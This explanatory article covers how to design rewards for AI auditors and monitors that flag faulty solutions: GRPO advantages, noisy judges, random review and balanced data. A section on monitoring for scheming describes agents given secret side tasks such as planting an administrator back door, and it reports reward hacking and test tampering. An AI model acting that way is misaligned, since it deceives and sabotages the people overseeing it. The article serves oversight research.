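# Reward design for AI auditors that detect errors in solutions

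## What an auditor does and how a reward shapes it

An AI auditor is a model that reads another model's solution to a task and flags the solution if it looks wrong. Developers can train an auditor by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score, called the reward, for each output and becomes more likely to produce outputs that score well. The developers must decide how much reward the auditor gets for finding an error, for missing one, and for flagging a correct solution. Depending on these amounts, the trained auditor may flag nearly every solution, almost none, or some share in between.

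Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, built a pipeline of two language models, a solver and an auditor. The solver receives a programming problem and either writes Python code or abstains. The auditor then reads the problem and the code. If it finds a fault, it writes a single test (a Python "assert" statement) that a correct program should pass and the faulty one should fail. If it finds none, it abstains, and the solution is accepted. Suppose the problem asks for the median of a list of numbers, and the solver's code sorts the list and returns one element from the middle. This works only for lists of odd length. An auditor that notices the error could assert that the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5, and the code would fail the test.

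A judge, which must be separate from the auditor, determines whether the code was in fact wrong. Agarwal and colleagues used the benchmark's own tests as the judge. In other settings the judge is an expert or another model, which may get it wrong. The principal is the person or organisation the auditor works for. Many papers call the auditor a critic, a verifier or a monitor. A critic usually explains what is wrong as well as giving a verdict.

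### Why developers want trained auditors

The underlying research problem is scalable oversight, the supervision of models whose work people cannot fully check. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, described it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) argued that language models had already passed the point at which typical people could consistently evaluate their output without help. Even unreliable help can be useful. In the experiments of Bowman and colleagues, people who consulted an unreliable chat model did substantially better than either the model alone or the same people unaided.

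Sheer volume adds to the difficulty. More than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges now comes from its model Claude, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, and the company runs an automated Claude reviewer on all proposed code changes, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, described a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, and 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. (A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey.)

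Checking a solution may take less computation than producing one. Writing a correct change to a program can require a broad search, while refuting an incorrect one may take only a few well-chosen checks. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* about the code reviewer they trained at OpenAI. Their reviewer found a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation used by the model that wrote the code. However, the test set held only bugs that people had already found, and performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code when the reviewer had less computation.

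Prompting a capable model to review code is the obvious alternative to training one. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5, given a default prompt and only the changed lines, identified many important bugs but also raised many false alarms. The model they trained for review made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments, but it also had more tools, so training does not explain the whole difference.

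Monitors that flag misaligned conduct, such as a coding agent tampering with its tests, raise the same reward questions. Trębacz and colleagues group code review with monitors that read a model's reasoning or actions. Such a monitor also has to flag or pass what it reads, and its trainer has to decide how heavily to penalize false alarms and misses. Its verdicts are harder to check, because no test suite can determine whether an agent meant to deceive.

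### Four outcomes and how to count them

An auditor can flag a wrong solution (a catch) or pass it (a miss), and it can flag a right solution (a false alarm) or pass it (a correct pass). In the pipeline of Agarwal and colleagues, the auditor can miss an error either by abstaining or by writing a test that the faulty code passes.

Three ratios summarise these counts. The base rate is the share of all solutions that are wrong. Precision is the share of flagged solutions that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong solutions that the auditor flags.

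Take 1,000 solutions, of which 200 are wrong, so that the base rate is 20%. The auditor cannot see which ones are wrong. It can only sort them by how suspicious they look:

- 600 solutions look sound, and 5% of them are wrong (30 errors);
- 300 look doubtful, and 30% of them are wrong (90 errors);
- 100 look bad, and 80% of them are wrong (80 errors).

Better evidence would separate right from wrong more cleanly. With the evidence fixed, all that remains is to decide which groups to flag.

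| Groups flagged | Catches | False alarms | Misses | Correct passes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 200 | 800 | – | 0% |
| The 100 at 80% | 80 | 20 | 120 | 780 | 80% | 40% |
| Also the 300 at 30% | 170 | 230 | 30 | 570 | 42.5% | 85% |
| All 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 100% |

Flagging the doubtful group more than doubles recall and roughly halves precision. The choice of reward largely affects whether the auditor flags those 300 solutions, and most of the argument over payoffs is about how it should handle them.

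Precision also depends on the solver. The auditor in the third row flags 85% of wrong solutions and about 29% of right ones. If it flagged at the same rates for a better solver, with a base rate of 5%, its precision would drop from 42.5% to about 13%, even though it would be no worse at detecting errors. Base rates vary widely in practice. At the start of training, 62% of the attempts by Agarwal and colleagues' solver on their validation problems were wrong, and for the same base model the figure was 85% on a harder set of programming-contest problems.

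### From a reward to a change in behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains an auditor by repeating a loop over many solutions. The auditor reads a solution and picks a verdict at random according to its current probabilities. The judge determines whether the solution was wrong, and a rule turns the outcome into a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make verdicts with high rewards more probable and those with low rewards less probable.

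When Agarwal and colleagues say that a reward incentivises a behaviour, they mean only that the training signal makes that behaviour more probable. The argument does not require the auditor model to know about its reward or reason about it.

A raw reward is hard to interpret alone. One point is a good result on a hard solution and an ordinary one on an easy solution, so the algorithm needs a baseline for comparison. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method, trains a second model to predict the reward, and that model is typically about as large as the first. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. The resulting score is the advantage:

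advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token of an output receives that output's advantage. A positive advantage pushes the output's probability up, and a negative one pushes it down. A clipping rule limits how much any single update can gain from changing the probabilities.

An auditor's prompt contains one fixed solution, and Agarwal and colleagues sampled eight auditor outputs for each solution. Suppose the solution is wrong, two of the eight outputs flag it, and the reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. The group's mean reward is 0.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each flag gets an advantage of +1.73 and each pass gets −0.58, so training makes the auditor more likely to flag similar solutions. If the solution were right, the six passes would get +0.58 each and the two flags −1.73 each.

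In the example of 1,000 solutions, the 300 doubtful ones look alike to the auditor, so what it learns from each affects how it treats the others. 90 of them push it towards flagging and 210 towards passing. Under this one-or-nothing reward, the balance favours passing the whole group.

If all eight verdicts on a solution agree, their rewards are normally equal, and comparing them within the group gives each an advantage of zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) notes.) An auditor that passes a wrong solution all eight times therefore learns nothing from it, however large the penalty for a miss. The penalty can only work if the auditor sometimes flags such solutions.

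The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all outputs score the same. When only one of eight verdicts is right, it gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1.0 for each right verdict when four are right. Some researchers drop the division for this reason, but this weakens the signal from rare successes. The division can also cancel the difference between large and small rewards, which matters when a trainer assigns different rewards to different outcomes.

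### The auditor's reward and the principal's values

The principal cares about outcomes and uses the reward to get them. Agarwal and colleagues define the principal's values separately from the auditor's reward. Their principal assigns 1.0 to a correct pass, 0.5 to a catch, 0.1 to an abstention by the solver, −0.3 to a false alarm and −1.0 to a miss. They intend these values mainly as a ranking of outcomes. If the values are taken literally, the principal gets 694 points when the auditor flags only the 100 worst-looking solutions, 556 when it also flags the 300 doubtful ones, and 600 when it flags nothing.

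A different principal would want the doubtful solutions flagged. Trębacz and colleagues value a reported bug by the chance that the report is correct times the cost it saves, minus the cost of checking it, minus the chance that it is incorrect times the cost of a false alarm. If, for illustration, catching a real bug saves 10 units, a check costs 1 and a false alarm costs 2, then a flag is worth 6.6 units to this principal in the group at 80%, 0.6 in the group at 30%, and −2.4 in the group at 5%.

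The same organisation can weigh recall and precision differently for different uses. For checks used while training a code-writing model, Trębacz and colleagues prioritise catching as many mistakes as possible and tolerate false alarms. For the reviewer that developers see, they accept somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision, reasoning that people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms.

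Copying the principal's values into the reward does not guarantee the behaviour the principal wants. Much of the 1.0 for a correct pass credits the auditor for the solver's work. On any one solution, the auditor's training depends on how the reward for flagging compares with the reward for passing, so adding the same bonus to both changes nothing under GRPO. Rewards can also have effects their designers did not intend. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics on grade-school mathematics problems and based the reward on the solver's second attempt, made after it had read the critique. When they rewarded any correct second attempt, the critic became conservative and many errors went uncorrected. When they gave 1.0 for a corrected error and only 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right, the critic became aggressive. The solver fixed more errors, but the critic did not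 reliably stop it from changing right answers to wrong ones.

### Families of reward

Researchers use three kinds of reward. A fixed binary reward gives 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one throughout training. Xi and colleagues used this rule for the first stage of their method. A graded reward has more than two levels, which may depend on the kind of mistake, the distance from a true score or the auditor's stated confidence. Agarwal and colleagues use graded rewards by default: 1 for catching an error, −1 for a test that wrongly fails correct code, and 0.05 for declining to flag a right solution. A learned reward comes from a trained model that assesses what the auditor wrote. OpenAI used such a model with CriticGPT, its 2024 critic of ChatGPT's code. By searching for critiques that the model scored highly, the company could adjust how aggressively CriticGPT looked for problems.

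The trainer also decides whether to keep a graded reward's payoffs fixed throughout training or make them adaptive, revising them in response to the behaviour they produce. Agarwal and colleagues trained one auditor on their default payoffs throughout. For another, a controller chose among eight sets of payoffs after each round of training, guided by the principal's values on held-out problems.

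## Obtaining the verdicts on which the reward depends

The trainer needs a verdict from the judge to compute any of these rewards. Training moves the auditor towards agreement with the judge, so the auditor learns to repeat any mistake the judge makes consistently. Verdicts are easy to obtain for code with tests and for mathematics with known answers. For other tasks, the trainer has to pay people for verdicts, rely on another model or plant errors in the solutions.

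### Tests and reference answers

For code, verdicts usually come from a test suite. Once someone has written the tests, getting a verdict takes only as long as running them. Agarwal and colleagues ran each program in a sandbox that allowed one second per test and 256 MB of memory, and they describe feedback from executable tests as unusually clean. The verdict can still be wrong, because a correct program fails if it runs too slowly and a faulty program passes if no test triggers the fault.

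Gaps in the tests can penalize good auditing. Suppose the benchmark tests the faulty median program from the earlier example only on lists of odd length. The program passes, so it counts as correct, and an auditor that exposes the bug gets the −1 for a false alarm.

For mathematics, a program can compare the solver's final answer with a reference answer. Such checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one written in an unexpected form. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang et al., 2025) cites an analysis in which more than 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were right. Language-model judges handle unusual formats better but are easier to fool. The paper also cites work in which such judges accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that began with a phrase such as "Let's solve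 this problem step by step".

A right answer can also rest on wrong reasoning. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues sampled solutions with right final answers from a 7-billion-parameter model and checked the steps by hand. A substantial share contained errors, and the share was larger for harder problems. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) documents similar cases on olympiad problems. The problem also occurs in stronger models. For *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), PhD-level experts examined 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and confirmed illegitimate shortcuts in 35.2% of them. The researchers over-sampled suspicious solutions, so 35.2% is not the rate among ordinary ones.

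Checking a solution's final answer against a reference answer is adequate if the principal will use only that answer. But when people will rely on the argument itself, as with a proof, labels produced this way teach the auditor to pass bad arguments that reach the correct answer.

### Labels for individual steps

To catch flawed reasoning, the trainer needs verdicts on each step of a solution. People can supply them, as they did for PRM800K, a public set of step labels for mathematics problems, but Zhang and colleagues note that most researchers use automated methods because of the cost. Human expertise is also limited, and Leike (2024) pointed out in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that on hard enough tasks there will eventually be no better-qualified people left to hire.

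Sampled continuations can replace an expert's verdict on a step. The trainer cuts the solution off after that step and has a model finish it several times, often eight. The share of continuations that reach the reference answer estimates whether the step was sound. Under a common rule, the step counts as right if at least one continuation succeeds. The method still needs a reference answer, and it takes a lot of compute. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ten-step solution that requires 80 continuations.

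The estimate measures whether the continuing model can reach the answer from that point, not whether the step is right. Suppose a step is correct but the problem is hard, and the model succeeds from there only 20% of the time. All eight continuations fail with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%, in which case the correct step is labeled "wrong". Now suppose a step is wrong, but the model corrects the error 10% of the time. At least one of eight continuations succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, in which case the wrong step is labeled "right". Ding and colleagues found both kinds of mistake when they compared such labels with human ones. The labels that marked an error too early were concentrated on questions that the continuing model seldom solved. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also describes these labels as highly sensitive to the model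 that produces the continuations.

Zhang and colleagues compared three sources of labels by using each to train a 7-billion-parameter model to score steps. They tested whether the models could find the first wrong step in human-checked solutions, or recognise that there was none. The scores below are F1 scores, here the harmonic mean of accuracy on wrong solutions and accuracy on right ones. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, and the two rightmost sets contain olympiad-level problems.

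| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Human labels gave the best average with less than a third of the samples. Sampled continuations worked best on the easy problems and very badly on the hard ones, which the continuing model often fails to solve. The first two rows use the same solutions, so the difference between them comes from the labels. The human labels came from a different set of solutions, so comparisons with them may also reflect the difference in solutions.

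These models learned by ordinary classification. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a critic by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final judgment and 0 otherwise. The critic's average F1 score rose from 54.1 to 67.1 with 40,700 human-labelled examples, and to 63.5 with 14,200 examples labelled by sampling continuations. The two sets also differed in size and problems, so the difference in labels may not explain the whole gap.

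The cheaper labels probably did so well because Yang and colleagues filtered them strictly. They accepted a step as the first error only if every continuation from it and from all later steps failed, and more than half of the continuations from each earlier step succeeded. They discarded wrong solutions that did not fit this pattern. Zhang and colleagues kept an example only if a model judge and the sampled continuations agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the data, and training on it worked about as well as training on all of the model judge's labels. Such filters may also remove the ambiguous solutions that an auditor most needs to practice on.

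### Planted errors

A trainer who cannot tell whether a solution is wrong can deliberately insert a flaw into a copy of it. Leike uses the term "tampers" for such changes to a response or a record of an agent's actions. The altered copy is most likely worse than the original, however good the original was, so the two form a labelled pair. Inserting a mistake is usually much easier than finding one, so a fairly weak model can produce training data for a stronger one.

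A pair only provides a comparison between two solutions, but a reward for flagging errors requires a label for each one. If the trainer labels every original "right", some of those labels will be false. For example, if 10% of the originals already contain errors, 10% of the labels are false, and an auditor that finds one of these errors receives the same reward as if it had raised a false alarm. Using originals written by experts and checked by other people reduces this problem.

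One experiment used proofs of this kind from ProofWiki, an online collection. The experimenter started with 2,000 proofs and had GPT-4.1 insert subtle mistakes. OpenAI's o4-mini, the stronger mathematician of the two, then learned by reinforcement learning to state its confidence in a proof on a scale from 0 to 100. The reward was

reward = 1 − |stated confidence − target| / 100

with −0.2 for a badly formatted response. If the target for a flawed proof is 0, a confidence of 80 earns 0.2 and a confidence of 10 earns 0.9. The training set contained no problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

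As a test, the trained model graded other models' solutions to the 2025 IMO and the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which human experts had already scored. On the USAMO, its totals differed from the experts' by an average of 5.91 points out of 42. This was a 46% improvement on the untrained o4-mini and better than the larger o3. On the IMO, it again beat the untrained model but did worse than o3. When o3 wrote four solutions to each USAMO problem and the trained model picked the best, o3's score rose by 32%. Each competition has only six problems, so these figures are rough.

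The same data helped other models much less. Qwen 3 8B's reward on planted errors rose by 23%, compared with 13% for o4-mini, but it barely improved at grading the competition solutions. It had evidently learned something about the errors GPT-4.1 inserted that did not help with errors solvers make themselves. The open models also received little training, so more might have changed the result. Even o4-mini graded strong models' solutions less accurately than weak models', perhaps because strong models' errors are less obvious. It also tended to overrate its own solutions.

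Leike warned that the distribution of inserted errors matters a lot and that making them natural is difficult. An auditor may learn to spot a change of style in an altered line, or to look only for the kinds of error that the inserting model tends to make. OpenAI's code critic, which was trained on bugs that people had inserted, missed fewer such bugs than ChatGPT did. But when people used it to find programs in which a model had made errors without being asked to, the improvement in their accuracy was not statistically significant. As a next step, Leike suggests training models to insert flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible.

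Planting errors also changes the base rate, since half of the solutions in a set of pairs are wrong. Suppose a feature is twice as common in wrong solutions as in right ones. A solution with this feature has a 67% chance of being wrong if it comes from the pairs, but a chance of less than 10% if it comes from a deployed solver that gets only 5% of its solutions wrong. An auditor that judges deployed solutions as it learned to judge the pairs will raise too many false alarms, unless the trainer mixes in enough unaltered solutions.

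### When the label is "misaligned"

An auditor that looks for misalignment needs labels about what the solver was trying to do, because a wrong solution may be an honest mistake and a program that passes every test may contain a deliberate back door. Outcome tests also cannot safely answer some questions. Leike's example is whether an agent's actions harmed a person, since running the experiment could hurt someone.

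Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, obtained labels by specifying which records would contain scheming, which they define as actively deceiving people about one's actions and intentions while pursuing misaligned goals. Current models rarely do this spontaneously. For training data, the researchers had models write or act out 2,000 records of agents at work, half of them scheming. They filtered the records with models that were given the hidden strategy, so these models only had to confirm that the agent had carried it out. A filter with no more information than the monitor would probably have missed the same cases as the monitor and removed them from the data.

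The test data came from agents working in real software environments. Some received a secret side task as well as their main one. For example, an agent asked to add cloud storage might also have to insert an administrator's back door. The researchers labelled a run as scheming if an automatic check confirmed that the agent had completed a side task, and as harmless if the agent had no side task. They left out the runs in which the agent failed to complete its side task, about 49% of all runs with side tasks. The monitor saw the agent's actions but not its assignment or private reasoning.

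These labels are reliable about what happened but are weaker evidence about motives, because the agents were following instructions. Failed sabotage is missing from the data, though a principal would surely want to hear about it, and an agent that misbehaved without a side task would be labeled "harmless". Storf and colleagues used their data to choose prompts for monitors and did no reinforcement learning. The chosen monitors detected scheming in the more realistic environments, but extensive optimization on the synthetic records did no better than a simple search over prompts, and optimizing further led to overfitting. Training on a reward computed from such labels would apply far more optimization pressure than choosing a prompt, so it would probably lead to overfitting too.

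### How wrong labels distort the reward

When a judge's error rates are known, their effect on the auditor can be calculated. Suppose the auditor earns 1 if its verdict agrees with the judge's and 0 otherwise. Let *a* be the share of right solutions that the judge calls wrong, and *b* the share of wrong solutions that it calls right. On a wrong solution, a flag earns 1 − *b* on average and a pass earns *b*. On a right solution, a flag earns *a* and a pass earns 1 − *a*. If the solution is wrong with probability *p*, then:

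expected reward for flagging = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

expected reward for passing = *pb* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)

Flagging a solution earns a higher expected reward than passing it when *p*(1 − 2*b*) is greater than (1 − *p*)(1 − 2*a*), where *p* is the probability that the solution is wrong, *a* is the rate at which the judge rejects right solutions, and *b* is the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. With a perfect judge, this happens when *p* is above 50%. If the two error rates are equal and below 50%, the threshold stays at 50%, but the difference in reward shrinks and learning slows down. Unequal error rates move the threshold. For example, a judge that rejects 20% of right solutions and accepts 5% of wrong ones lowers it to 40%, so the auditor learns to flag some solutions that are more likely right than wrong.

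If a model judge is wrong more than half the time on some type of solution, rewarding the auditor for agreeing with the judge trains it to make the same error. For example, if the judge accepts 66.8% of wrong solutions that open with a reassuring phrase, the auditor earns 0.332 on average for flagging one and 0.668 for passing it, so it learns to pass them.

If the judge makes mistakes, a large reward for catches can lead the auditor to flag everything. Suppose the reward is 5 for a catch, −1 for a false alarm and 0 for a pass, and the judge calls 20% of correct solutions wrong. Flagging a solution that is certainly correct then earns 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 on average, which is more than passing it would earn. Agarwal and colleagues show more generally that when the judge is fallible and the reward for catches is large enough, constant auditing becomes the best policy even if the solver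 always behaves well.

Cai and colleagues show how to correct a noisy reward when its error rates are known. The same method can correct the judge's verdict. Write the verdict as 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "right", and replace it with

corrected verdict = (verdict − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

which on average equals the truth. For the checker with *a* = 20% and *b* = 5%, "wrong" becomes 1.07 and "right" becomes −0.27. Let a flag earn the corrected verdict and a pass earn 1 minus it. A flag then beats a pass by 1.13 when the judge says "wrong", and a pass beats a flag by 1.53 when the judge says "right". The extra weight on "right" offsets the judge's surplus of "wrong" verdicts and returns the threshold to 50%. As *a* + *b* approaches 1, the divisor approaches zero and the corrected rewards become very large in both directions, which makes training unstable.

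GRPO can cancel this correction because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns leads of 1.13 and 1.53 into the same advantage. To avoid the equivalent problem in their own setting, Cai and colleagues feed their corrected values directly into the update, without normalizing them by group. Their second correction needs only the rate at which the checker rejects right answers. They estimate that rate during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers.

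In their experiments, models trained on mathematics with corrected rewards did better than models trained with noisy rewards and nearly as well as models trained with noise-free rewards. However, these models were solvers rather than auditors. The theory also assumes that the judge errs at the same rate on every solution, which isn't true if particular phrases can mislead the judge. The corrections still helped in tests that broke this assumption.

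### When the judge can check only some solutions

If the judge is an expert or a long debate between models, the principal may not be able to afford a verdict on every solution. The obvious economy is to review only what the auditor flags. But then an auditor that flags nothing never pays for a miss, and the principal never learns how many errors got through. Agarwal and colleagues propose a protocol with random review, which works as follows:

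1. The solver submits an answer or abstains. Abstentions get a score of their own and do not go to the judge.
2. The auditor reads the answer and either flags or passes it.
3. The judge reviews every flagged answer. It also reviews each unflagged answer with probability ρ (rho). The random draw takes place after the answer and the verdict are final, and neither model can see it.
4. The trainer pays according to the auditor's verdict and the judge's. A review can reveal a catch, a false alarm, a miss or a correct pass, and an exposed miss can cost both the auditor and the solver.

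An unreviewed answer has no verdict, so the trainer should not record it as correct.

Random review gives every miss some chance of exposure, but the auditor may still do better by staying silent. Suppose a solution is 50% likely to be wrong, the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 4 for an exposed miss, and all other outcomes carry no penalty. Flagging then has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the judge reviews everything, silence has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the auditor should flag. If the judge reviews a passed solution with probability ρ = 0.1, the expected penalty for silence is only 0.5 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.2, and the auditor should pass the solution. Silence has the lower expected penalty whenever ρ is below 0.25.

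More generally, let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of an exposed miss. Flagging pays when the probability of error is above

*F* / (*F* + ρ*M*)

This threshold is 20% under full review and 71% when ρ is 0.1. In the earlier example of 1,000 solutions, the auditor would then stop flagging the 300 doubtful ones.

The direct remedy is to divide the penalty for a miss by ρ. With ρ at 0.1, the penalty rises from 4 to 40, and the average penalty for silence is again 0.5 × 0.1 × 40 = 2. But the penalty for any single decision to stay silent becomes much less predictable. Under full review, silence incurs a penalty of 4 half the time and nothing otherwise, with a standard deviation of 2. With ρ at 0.1, it incurs a penalty of 40 one time in twenty, with a standard deviation of about 8.7. With ρ at 0.01, the penalty must be 400, and the standard deviation is about 28. The auditor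 then needs many more examples to learn the same behavior.

Under GRPO, the larger penalty may have no effect. Suppose all eight outputs pass a wrong solution, and the trainer decides at random, separately for each output, whether to review it. If only one is reviewed and penalized while the other seven earn zero, its advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 4 or 40, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A trainer who relies on the larger penalty has to drop that division.

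Sampling several verdicts per solution can also avoid the problem. If any of the eight outputs flags an error, the judge reviews the solution, and the trainer can use the result to score all eight. Each output that passes a wrong solution then receives the full penalty for a miss. If all eight pass the solution, the auditor would learn nothing from a review, because all eight would receive the same reward. However, the judge has to review every solution on which the auditor's verdicts differ.

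Random review is still necessary for measuring how well the system works. The reviewed solutions are not a representative sample, because they include every flagged solution and only a few of the others. Suppose the auditor flags the 100 worst-looking of 1,000 solutions, 80 of which are wrong, and passes the other 900, of which 120 are wrong. With ρ at 0.1, the judge reviews about 90 of the passed solutions and finds about 12 that are wrong. In total, 92 of the 190 reviewed solutions are wrong, so estimating the base rate from them would give 48%, when the true rate is 20%.

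Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this. Each reviewed answer is weighted by 1 divided by its probability of review, so an answer the auditor flagged counts once and an unflagged one counts ten times. The 12 exposed misses then count as 120, and the estimated base rate is (80 + 120) / 1,000, or 20%. With the same weights and the values used earlier for the four outcomes, the principal's total value is 40 − 6 − 120 + 780 = 694 points, the same as under full review. Without weights, the average over reviewed answers is 0.53 points per solution, compared with a true average of 0.69.

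The weighted estimate is right on average, but it varies more as ρ falls. With ρ at 0.1, the estimate of 120 misses is typically off by about 33 through chance. With ρ at 0.01, the judge exposes only one or two misses, each counting for 100, and the typical error is about 109. Weighting also doesn't correct the judge's mistakes, so the result is the principal's value as the judge would measure it if it reviewed everything.

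## Paying one for a right verdict and nothing for a wrong one

Once the trainer has a verdict from the judge, the simplest reward checks whether the auditor's verdict matches it:

reward = 1 if the auditor's verdict equals the judge's, and 0 otherwise

The average of this fixed binary reward over many solutions is the share of verdicts that agree with the judge. If the judge is reliable, an auditor that maximises the reward maximises its accuracy. Some trainers give −1 instead of 0 for a wrong verdict. The average reward is then 2 × accuracy − 1, so the same behaviour maximises it.

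With a reliable judge, flagging a solution that is wrong with probability *p* earns *p* on average and passing it earns 1 − *p*, so flagging earns more when *p* is above 50%. In the example of 1,000 solutions, only the 100 bad-looking ones are above that threshold. Flagging only those gives 80 catches and 780 correct passes, an accuracy of 86%. Also flagging the 300 doubtful solutions would add 90 catches but lose 210 correct passes, lowering accuracy to 74%.

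An auditor that never flagged anything would score 80%. All of the auditor's skill is worth only six percentage points of reward.

### When silence earns the most

Those six points disappear if the solver gets better. In the example, 40% of wrong solutions look bad, and so do 2.5% of right ones. Suppose these rates stay the same but the share of solutions that are wrong falls from 20% to 5%. Out of 1,000 solutions, 20 of the 50 wrong ones now look bad, and so do about 24 of the 950 right ones. A bad-looking solution is only 46% likely to be wrong, so the auditor earns the most by passing everything. It is then 95% accurate and catches no errors.

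The table repeats the calculation for other base rates, with the evidence unchanged. The two highest base rates are the error rates given earlier for Agarwal and colleagues' untrained solver.

| Base rate | Chance of error if it looks sound | If doubtful | If bad | Groups worth flagging | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 8% | 46% | None | 95% |
| 20% | 5% | 30% | 80% | Bad | 86% |
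| 62% | 26% | 74% | 96% | Doubtful and bad | 80% |
| 85% | 54% | 91% | 99% | All | 85% |

With the same reward and the same evidence, an auditor will flag nothing if faults are rare enough and everything if they are common enough. Rare, serious faults are the hardest case. If one program in 1,000 contains a back door, a warning sign has to be about 1,000 times as common in programs with back doors as in clean ones before flagging a program earns more reward on average than passing it.

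### Balancing the training data

A common remedy is to train on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) adopted it in *Critique to Verify* after a failed run. They had rewarded a model for correctly labelling mathematics solutions "True" or "False", but about 75% of the solutions were wrong, and the model quickly drifted towards answering "False" to everything. They call this reward hacking, though it can happen even when the labels are correct, because an auditor that cannot yet tell right solutions from wrong ones does best by flagging all of them, which earns 0.75 on average. Sampling the two kinds in a 1:1 ratio solved the problem.

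Even a mild imbalance between right and wrong steps in the training data can make a judge worse. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge single steps of mathematical reasoning. The reward was 1 if the model's verdict matched a label obtained from sampled continuations and 0 otherwise. With balanced data, the model averaged 60.5 on ProcessBench, which asks for the first wrong step in human-labelled solutions. When 56.5% of the training steps were right, it averaged 47.9 and was strongly biased towards calling steps correct.

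The threshold alone cannot explain such a large drop, because a shift from 50% to 56.5% hardly moves it. Xiong and colleagues report that the bias grew during training until the model collapsed. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) may help to explain this. It shows that an update on one item also moves the model's verdicts on other items, by an amount that depends on how similar their gradients are. An auditor that cannot yet separate right steps from wrong ones will treat them much alike, so updates on the more common kind can move its verdicts on the other kind in the same direction.

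Balancing also changes which solutions the auditor learns to flag. The natural mix in the example has four right solutions for every wrong one, so balancing multiplies each solution's odds of error by four. The chance of error rises from 5% to 17% in the sound-looking group, from 30% to 63% in the doubtful group, and from 80% to 94% in the bad-looking group. Doubtful solutions are now more likely to be wrong than right, so the auditor learns to flag them. If it applies what it learned to the natural mix, it flags 400 solutions, with 170 catches and 230 false alarms.

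The auditor behaves as if its threshold on the natural mix were 20%, which is the base rate. This is true in general of balanced data. For any other mix, let π be the base rate among the solutions that the auditor will eventually check and *s* the share of wrong solutions in training. The threshold on the solutions it will check is

(1 − *s*)π / [(1 − *s*)π + *s*(1 − π)]

The threshold is 50% when *s* = π, and π when *s* = 50%. If the base rate is 20%, a principal who wants solutions flagged when their probability of being wrong is above 25% could train the auditor on three wrong solutions for every four right ones.

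Choosing the training data is therefore part of designing the reward. In the example, training on balanced data has the same optimum as training on the natural mix with a reward of 4 for flagging a wrong solution, 1 for passing a correct one and 0 for a wrong verdict. Under standard GRPO, however, only changing the data works. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the larger reward for flagging a wrong solution, but sampling wrong solutions four times as often increases the number of groups that push the auditor towards flagging.

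Even when the training data has equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, an auditor can earn the reward without looking for mistakes. Suppose a solver gets an easy problem right in all 16 attempts and a hard problem wrong in all 16. The auditor can give the right verdict on all 32 solutions just by judging how hard each problem is. In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) trained their mathematics verifier only on problems that had both right and wrong solutions. When they trained on all the problems instead, accuracy was lower, and the gap widened as training went on.

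### Groups in which every verdict agrees

An auditor learns nothing under GRPO from a group of identical verdicts, and such groups become common once it is confident. If it flags a solution with probability *h*, then all *n* verdicts agree with probability

*h*ⁿ + (1 − *h*)ⁿ

The chance that all eight verdicts in a group agree is less than 1% when *h* is 50%, but 66% when *h* is 5% and 92% when *h* is 1%. Unanimous groups do no harm if the auditor is right, but they waste computation if it confidently passes a wrong solution.

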